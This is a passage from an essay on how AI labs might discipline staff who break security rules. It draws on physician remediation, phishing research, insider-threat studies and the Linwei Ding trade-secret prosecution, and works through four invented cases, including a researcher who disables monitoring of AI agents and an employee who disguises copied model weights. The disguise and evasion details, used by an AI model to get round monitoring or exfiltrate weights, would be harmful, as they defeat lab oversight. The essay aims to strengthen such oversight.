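The last two changes were not statistically significant. Participants did not claim to have improved at everything, which is mildly reassuring. But they were recalling their old habits after the program had taught them to see those habits as a problem, which would tend to lower the "before" scores. All 20 were doing research at the time, but anyone who had lost a job was probably less likely to reply.

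Nobody knows whether the participants broke fewer rules afterwards. DuBois and colleagues asked the participants' institutions for feedback but did not get it, possibly because the institutions considered such matters confidential. There was also no control group, and a year-long investigation might make any researcher more careful even without the three-day program in St Louis.

Ordinary training has even less support. DuBois reports that his centre studied researchers with between zero and more than 300 hours of training in responsible research, and found no relationship between those hours and any outcome it measured. Researchers who knew more about the subject tended to make better decisions, so much of the training may simply teach people little. If a lab responds to a breach by making someone repeat an online course, it is probably wasting that person's time.

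### What an AI lab could use

Much of what works for doctors addresses illness, rudeness or lack of skill, which are not usually why a researcher skips a required review. Years of random tests make sense for addiction because relapse is common and easy to hide, but a programmer who merged code without approval because no reviewer was available needs a reviewer. The scientists' program is more useful here because it starts by identifying why each person lapsed, and labs can change the kinds of causes it finds. However, most of its participants ran their own teams, so its lessons apply better to a lab's team leaders than to junior engineers.

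A lab also has less power over people than a licensing board has. A doctor who loses a licence cannot practise in that state, while a dismissed AI researcher may start at a competitor within weeks, and the new employer may never learn why they were dismissed. Few researchers would accept five years of monitoring when they could work elsewhere. But a lab controls access to its models and computers, which its researchers need for most of their work. It could restore that access in stages over a few months as a researcher shows that the problem is under control, much as universities return suspended research privileges.

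The physician contract is worth copying in a shorter form. A written agreement could name the breach, the training, the checks and the date they end, and promise no further sanction for that breach if the person complies. Washington's experience suggests that the conditions should be few and clear. Since 2017, its medical commission has given each disciplined clinician a compliance officer, who explains the order in a call and checks in regularly. A similar officer at a lab would make researchers less likely to get into trouble again over a misunderstood form.

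Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for AI researchers. With the researcher's permission, the scientists' program tells an employer that the researcher has completed it and what is in the plan, but nothing else. That lets people speak frankly about what they did. But an AI researcher may be unable to explain a breach without revealing secrets, and telling an outside coach about it could be a second breach. A lab would have to clear the coach in advance, or employ one who does not report to the managers who decide on discipline.

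Labs are better placed than universities to find out whether remediation works. A lab may be able to tell from its logs whether someone who turned off monitoring has done it again. If it had more candidates for coaching than it could take at once, it could choose at random who went first and compare the two groups' breaches over the next six months. One lab would probably have too few cases for a firm answer, but several labs could pool their results without naming anyone.

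## A graded response applied to four breaches at an AI lab

Hospitals, airlines, courts and universities have each worked out part of a fair response, and an AI lab could combine the parts into one procedure. Nobody seems to have tested the combination below, so this section tries it on four invented cases, which are numbered. It also discusses the real prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, which shows how much the order of the steps matters.

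### The procedure

1. Contain the risk. The lab closes the leak, saves the logs and, if necessary, suspends access to the systems involved.
2. Establish the facts. Someone from outside the team reads the logs, finds the rule as it stood that day and checks how colleagues normally follow it.
3. Hear the person. The lab tells them in writing which rule they allegedly broke, how and when, and they answer before anyone decides.
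4. Apply the substitution test, using colleagues who don't know the outcome.
5. Classify the conduct as human error, at-risk behaviour, reckless behaviour or deliberate harm.
6. Credit a self-report. A prompt and complete report earns a much lighter response, on terms the lab has announced in advance.
7. Choose the lightest adequate response, meaning the mildest one likely to prevent a repeat. Whoever decides also writes down why anything milder would fail.
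8. Record the decision without the person's name, so that managers can treat the next similar case the same way.

Containment comes first because it doesn't depend on whose fault the breach was. The lab may need to phone the engineer at once to ask which folder is open, but that call is part of containment and not a hearing. Investigators should read the logs before the hearing, because otherwise they have to rely on the person's account. They should look for evidence that would clear the person as well as evidence against them. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University's work on employees who harm their employers, recommends this as a guard against confirmation bias.

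For a breach as small as a borrowed login, a manager could do a short version of the eight steps within an hour by checking one log, having one conversation and writing three lines. The full version is for cases where someone might lose pay, access or a job.

### Suspending access while the lab investigates

A precautionary suspension addresses the risk rather than the researcher's conduct, so it should be no broader or longer than the risk requires.

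| | Precaution | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Investigators have an open question, such as whether anyone copied the files | The lab has found that the person broke a rule |
| Scope | Only the systems involved | May include systems that have nothing to do with the breach |
| Length | Until investigators have their answer | A fixed term, or no stated end |
| Pay and personnel file | Full pay and no entry | Often lost pay or an entry on file |

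A precautionary suspension can become a penalty without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose investigators finish reading the logs on the fifth day and find nothing, but nobody restores the researcher's access until the fortieth. She has lost five weeks of work, and perhaps a place on a paper, for a breach she did not commit. To prevent this, the lab could restore access automatically on a set date unless someone other than her manager extends the suspension in writing and gives a reason.

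Colleagues also judge a suspension by how it looks. If a security guard walks someone out of the building, hardly anyone will believe an email that calls it a precaution. An escort is sometimes unavoidable when the lab suspects theft, but for anything less serious, a manager can explain the suspension in private and find the person other work.

### Invented case 1: an engineer exposes internal files

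At 10:10, an engineer sharing a folder of internal test results with a colleague picks the wrong setting, which lets anyone on the internet with the link open the folder. He notices at 10:50 and tells the security team at 10:55.

Security closes the link and finds that two unknown visitors downloaded a file. Three of his colleagues try the same task, and two pick the same setting because the menu offers it first. This was human error. The lab should thank him, change the menu so that public sharing needs a second person's approval, and keep the incident out of his personnel file. It has no reason to suspend his access, since he has shown that he will report a problem, and other staff would see a suspension as punishment for reporting. The downloads make the incident more serious for the lab without making his choice any worse.

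If he had made the folder public on purpose because the approved sharing tool was slow, that would be at-risk behaviour. He would still deserve credit for reporting it, but his manager should coach him and find out why the tool is slow.

### Evidence from phishing tests

Companies have more experience with another honest mistake, clicking a link in a fraudulent, or phishing, email. Many test their staff with fake phishing emails, and some punish people who click. *Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports a survey in which 42 per cent of organisations had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches.

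Official British advice is not to blame people who click on phishing emails. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the government's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that employers who appear to value an absence of reports give staff a reason to keep quiet. It suggests counting how many people reported a phishing email as well as how many clicked on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the centre has also urged organisations to abandon the blame culture around phishing, and described a better workplace in which someone who clicks reports it promptly and the security team thanks them.

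The advice is sensible, but it is stated more confidently than the evidence supports. CREST ran a laboratory experiment on simulated phishing in which people who clicked received either a brief message or a compulsory course, and some lost part of their payment. The researchers concluded that simulated phishing has training benefits but that some versions can damage people's wellbeing. They also warned that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting incidents. But CREST acknowledged in its full report that some claims about the harm done by these tests, including a long-term fall in reporting, "have not been directly tested".

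*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a field study published in March 2026, found a problem with the gentle approach. Employees who clicked on a fake email saw a friendly educational page and faced no penalty, but many kept clicking in later tests, especially when the page taught them very little. Even employees who spent time on the page kept clicking more than those who dismissed it. The effect almost disappeared only when the page made the danger feel real and gave employees a script for reporting suspicious emails. The researchers warn that running more tests with a bland page may make matters worse.

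Nobody in that study faced punishment, so it cannot show that punishment would have worked better. It does suggest that forgiving someone does not, by itself, teach them anything. The engineer who exposed the folder should hear what an outsider could have done with the test results, and practise checking a link before he sends it.

### Invented case 2: a team skips a required evaluation

A lab requires a four-day test for dangerous hacking abilities before staff may use a new model internally. One team has skipped the test for six of its last nine models. The team's release schedule allows two days between finishing a model and handing it over. The practice is discovered when a new employee asks about the missing results.

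The lab should first withdraw any untested models that staff are using and run the missing tests. Investigators should then examine the release schedule as carefully as the team's messages. Every engineer on the team passes the substitution test, because anyone who joined would have learned to skip the evaluation within a month. The team leader also passes if other leaders with the same schedule act the same way. Skipping the evaluation is at-risk behaviour that has become routine, and punishing one engineer for it would be arbitrary.

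An employer that has been lax about a rule should announce a change before enforcing it strictly, as labour arbitrators require. The lab could tell all its teams that it will not discipline anyone for evaluations they skipped before a certain date, provided they list them. After that date, the release software would block any model without a test result unless a named executive signed an exception. The team leader needs coaching on how to refuse an impossible deadline, and whoever set the deadline needs a similar conversation with their boss. The lab should make sure nobody on the team retaliates against the new employee.

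The amnesty should not cover anyone who entered false results for tests that never took place. Others can see when someone has skipped a test under pressure, but a false result leads them to believe that the model is safe. If investigators find one, they should open a separate case against the person who entered it, which could realistically end in dismissal. They should also ask whether a manager told that person to do it.

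### Invented case 3: a researcher switches off monitoring after a warning

In March a researcher turned off the software that records what AI agents do during her experiments because it slowed the experiments down. Her manager gave her a written warning and explained that the records are the lab's only way of noticing when an agent tries to leave its test environment. In May she turned the software off again for six hours overnight.

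The lab restores the monitoring and suspends her right to run agents, but she keeps her email and her other work. Investigators use network records to reconstruct what the agents did in those six hours and find nothing unusual. At the hearing, she says the software had crashed her experiment twice and a conference deadline was the next morning. Three colleagues say they would have woken the engineer on call.

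The breach was reckless because the March warning had explained the danger as well as the rule, and she took the risk anyway to meet a deadline. She also didn't report it, so she gets no credit for self-reporting.

A suitable response might be two weeks' suspension without pay and a final written warning. For six months she would also be unable to change monitoring settings, and she would regain her other rights in stages as she completes experiments with full records. Dismissal would be defensible, but it isn't necessary, because the lab can see at any moment whether her monitoring is running, and an automatic alert would make another attempt to turn it off almost certain to fail.

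Research on deterrence gives some support to both the penalty and the alert. *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations* (2019) found that employees' attitudes to breaking security rules depended on how certain and severe they thought the sanctions were. Making misconduct harder, riskier and less rewarding also affected their attitudes. But the study surveyed attitudes, so, like the hospital surveys on error reporting, it is weak evidence of what people do.

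If she had reported the crashes in April and her manager had replied that she could switch the monitoring off when she had to, she would have been following an instruction, and the lab should investigate the manager.

### Invented case 4: an employee copies model weights and lies

A security alert shows that an employee's laptop has sent part of a model's weights to his personal cloud account. Within the hour, the lab cuts off all of his access, locks the laptop remotely, cancels his building pass and asks the cloud company to preserve the account. This suspension is much broader than the one in the monitoring case because he may have the means to do irreparable harm. It is still a precaution, and he remains on full pay.

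Investigators read his logs for the past year before they speak to him. They find that he selected the files by hand, renamed them to look like holiday photographs and uploaded them over three evenings. When they ask whether he has ever moved company files to a personal account, he says no. They show him the records, and he says someone else must have used his laptop. Door records and a video call show he was at the keyboard.

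No colleague would have done this, and coaching would not make it safe to give him access again. The lab should dismiss him, go to court to recover the files and report him to the police. Because he lied, the lab cannot believe him when he says that he gave nobody a copy.

The case depends on whether he knew about the copy. If a backup program had copied the folder automatically, his denial would have been honest and the breach would be human error, perhaps caused by a badly configured laptop. This takes a few minutes to check, and the possibility is a good reason to hold a hearing even when the case looks obvious.

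### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of AI chips into a single supercomputer. According to The Wire China's account of his trial, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into a notes app on his work laptop. In May 2022 he began converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to his personal Google account. He was also talking to a Chinese startup that wanted him as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

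Google had noticed only 66 of the files. On 8 December one of its investigators, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video. Ding was in China raising money, but he said he had no other job and was not looking for one. Fuller had him sign a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and then closed the case. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He gave notice on 26 December, so he apparently downloaded them after signing the affidavit.

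A few days later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched his startup to investors in Beijing. Google cut off his network access within an hour but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. By then he had entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

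A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the seven counts of trade secret theft, although he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned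 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google's first response was lenient, and it failed because Fuller questioned Ding before finding out what Ding had done. Google's security staff testified that their software tracks six million uploads and downloads a day, and that Ding's way of copying removed the labels that would have set off an alarm. That explains why nobody noticed him for 18 months, but not why, once Google had his name, nobody searched its records of his other uploads before accepting his word.

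Ding's lawyers argued that he had taken notes to remember his own work. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one of them as telling the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. This matters much more to a court choosing a sentence than to an employer. Another of his lawyers told the jury, "You can be a bad employee. That is not a crime." She was right, and Google could have dismissed him for the uploads and the lie without proving a crime.

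### The case for being stricter

Someone worried about spies could accept all of this and still think the procedure is too lenient. Forgiving a nurse's mistake can usually help a hospital treat the next patient more safely, but a lab cannot undo the loss of a model's weights. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* makes the same point about Google's files, which are "still gone" whichever law Ding broke. If one leak could let a hostile government or a terrorist group use a dangerous model, even a small reduction in the risk might justify treating many honest people harshly.

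Leniency might also attract spies. A spy could expose an unimportant folder, report it as a mistake and learn how quickly the security team reacts, without being punished. Small breaches that everyone tolerates can also hide large ones. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge at the office in California to make it look as if he was there. She testified that colleagues often did this for each other after Google told staff to return to the office. If Google had enforced its badge rule, it might have caught Ding sooner.

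The badge rule is a good argument for enforcement, but enforcement can begin with coaching. The spy's trick is also less useful than it looks, because a self-report reduces the penalty but not the investigation. The security team would still read the logs, and the record of past cases would make a second supposed accident stand out. Credit should also cover only what the person discloses, so someone who admits to taking 66 files but has taken 1,200 should get none.

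The main objection to strictness is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and hidden leaks stay open longer. Suppose that staff accidentally expose 50 folders a year, and that an outsider has a 1 per cent chance per day of finding each one while it is open. If staff report every exposure within an hour, outsiders would find about one folder in 48 years. If harsh penalties make staff more careful and cut exposures to 25, but staff hide ten of them for 30 days each, every hidden folder has a 26 per cent chance of being found, and outsiders would find two or three a year.

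These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how long a hidden exposure lasts. If the lab's own software found every open folder within a day, outsiders would find about one hidden folder in ten years, and strictness would do far less harm. As with the self-reporting model in aviation, a lab with better detection can be stricter.

This reply does not hold for deliberate theft, since a thief will not report himself under any policy. The lab should be strict about theft, and the procedure is. But relying on the threat of punishment alone would be unwise. Ding went ahead even though each of his theft counts carried up to ten years in prison. We can't tell much from one case about how many others the law has deterred, but a system that requires two people to approve any copy of the weights would stop a thief whether or not he feared punishment.

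### Whether support reduces insider threats

Harsh treatment could also create some of the threats that a lab fears. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon examined three incidents in which disgruntled insiders deliberately did harm. They judged that all three people had felt unsupported by their employer, but only one had felt disconnected from colleagues.

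They then surveyed people who run programs against insider threats and received 23 usable replies, each from a different organisation. The respondents estimated how often staff stole data or sabotaged systems, how well staff thought the organisation supported them, and how fairly it treated them. Organisations whose staff were thought to feel better supported had less misbehaviour. Fairer treatment was also linked to less misbehaviour, but more weakly.

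Moore and colleagues say they cannot generalise from this sample or show that support was the cause. In addition, the same person estimated both measures for each organisation, so a security manager who likes her employer may overestimate how happy the staff are and underestimate how much they steal. Only 22 per cent of respondents answered every question, so the researchers had to fill the gaps with statistical estimates.

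*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* makes a stronger claim, calling the wider literature "a convincing body of evidence" for adopting supportive practices now. The evidence may be convincing on morale and staff turnover, but it is much weaker on theft. Still, the article's practical advice is modest. It recommends keeping the usual controls and pairing them with something that makes them easier to accept, such as a confidential grievance procedure alongside sanctions, or more freedom at work alongside monitoring. A lab loses little by trying this, even if the effect on theft is small.

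Support is also aimed mainly at employees with a grievance. Ding seems to have wanted to run his own company, and a kinder manager might not have changed that. A spy who took the job to steal would be even harder to win over. The lab has to depend on its controls for these people.

### Who decides when managers have something to hide

The procedure works only if whoever runs it wants to know the truth. In the second invented case, the person best placed to discipline the team is probably the executive who set the two-day schedule. In the third, a manager who had approved switching off the monitoring would be tempted to claim not to remember doing so. Managers in this position may punish a junior employee to deflect attention from themselves, or forgive everyone so that nobody asks further questions.

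A simple rule would exclude from the decision anyone who set the deadline, approved the exception, designed the failed safeguard or was criticized by the employee. A panel of three could then decide most cases, with one member each from security, an unrelated research team and human resources. The person who gathered the facts should present them to the panel but not vote.

Everyone on that panel works for the senior executives, so a case that embarrasses them should go to the board's safety committee and a reviewer from outside the company, such as a retired judge or an arbitrator, whom the lab has already cleared to see confidential evidence. The same should happen whenever the employee has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer could then check the record of past decisions to see whether the lab has given the same penalty to someone who had raised no concern.

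Board members are not neutral either, since a scandal can lower the company's value and damage their own reputations. The outside reviewer therefore needs the power to publish a short statement, without names or secrets, if the board rejects the findings. The lab also pays the reviewer, who may go easy on it in the hope of more work. A single fixed term, paid in advance and not renewable, would remove most of that temptation.
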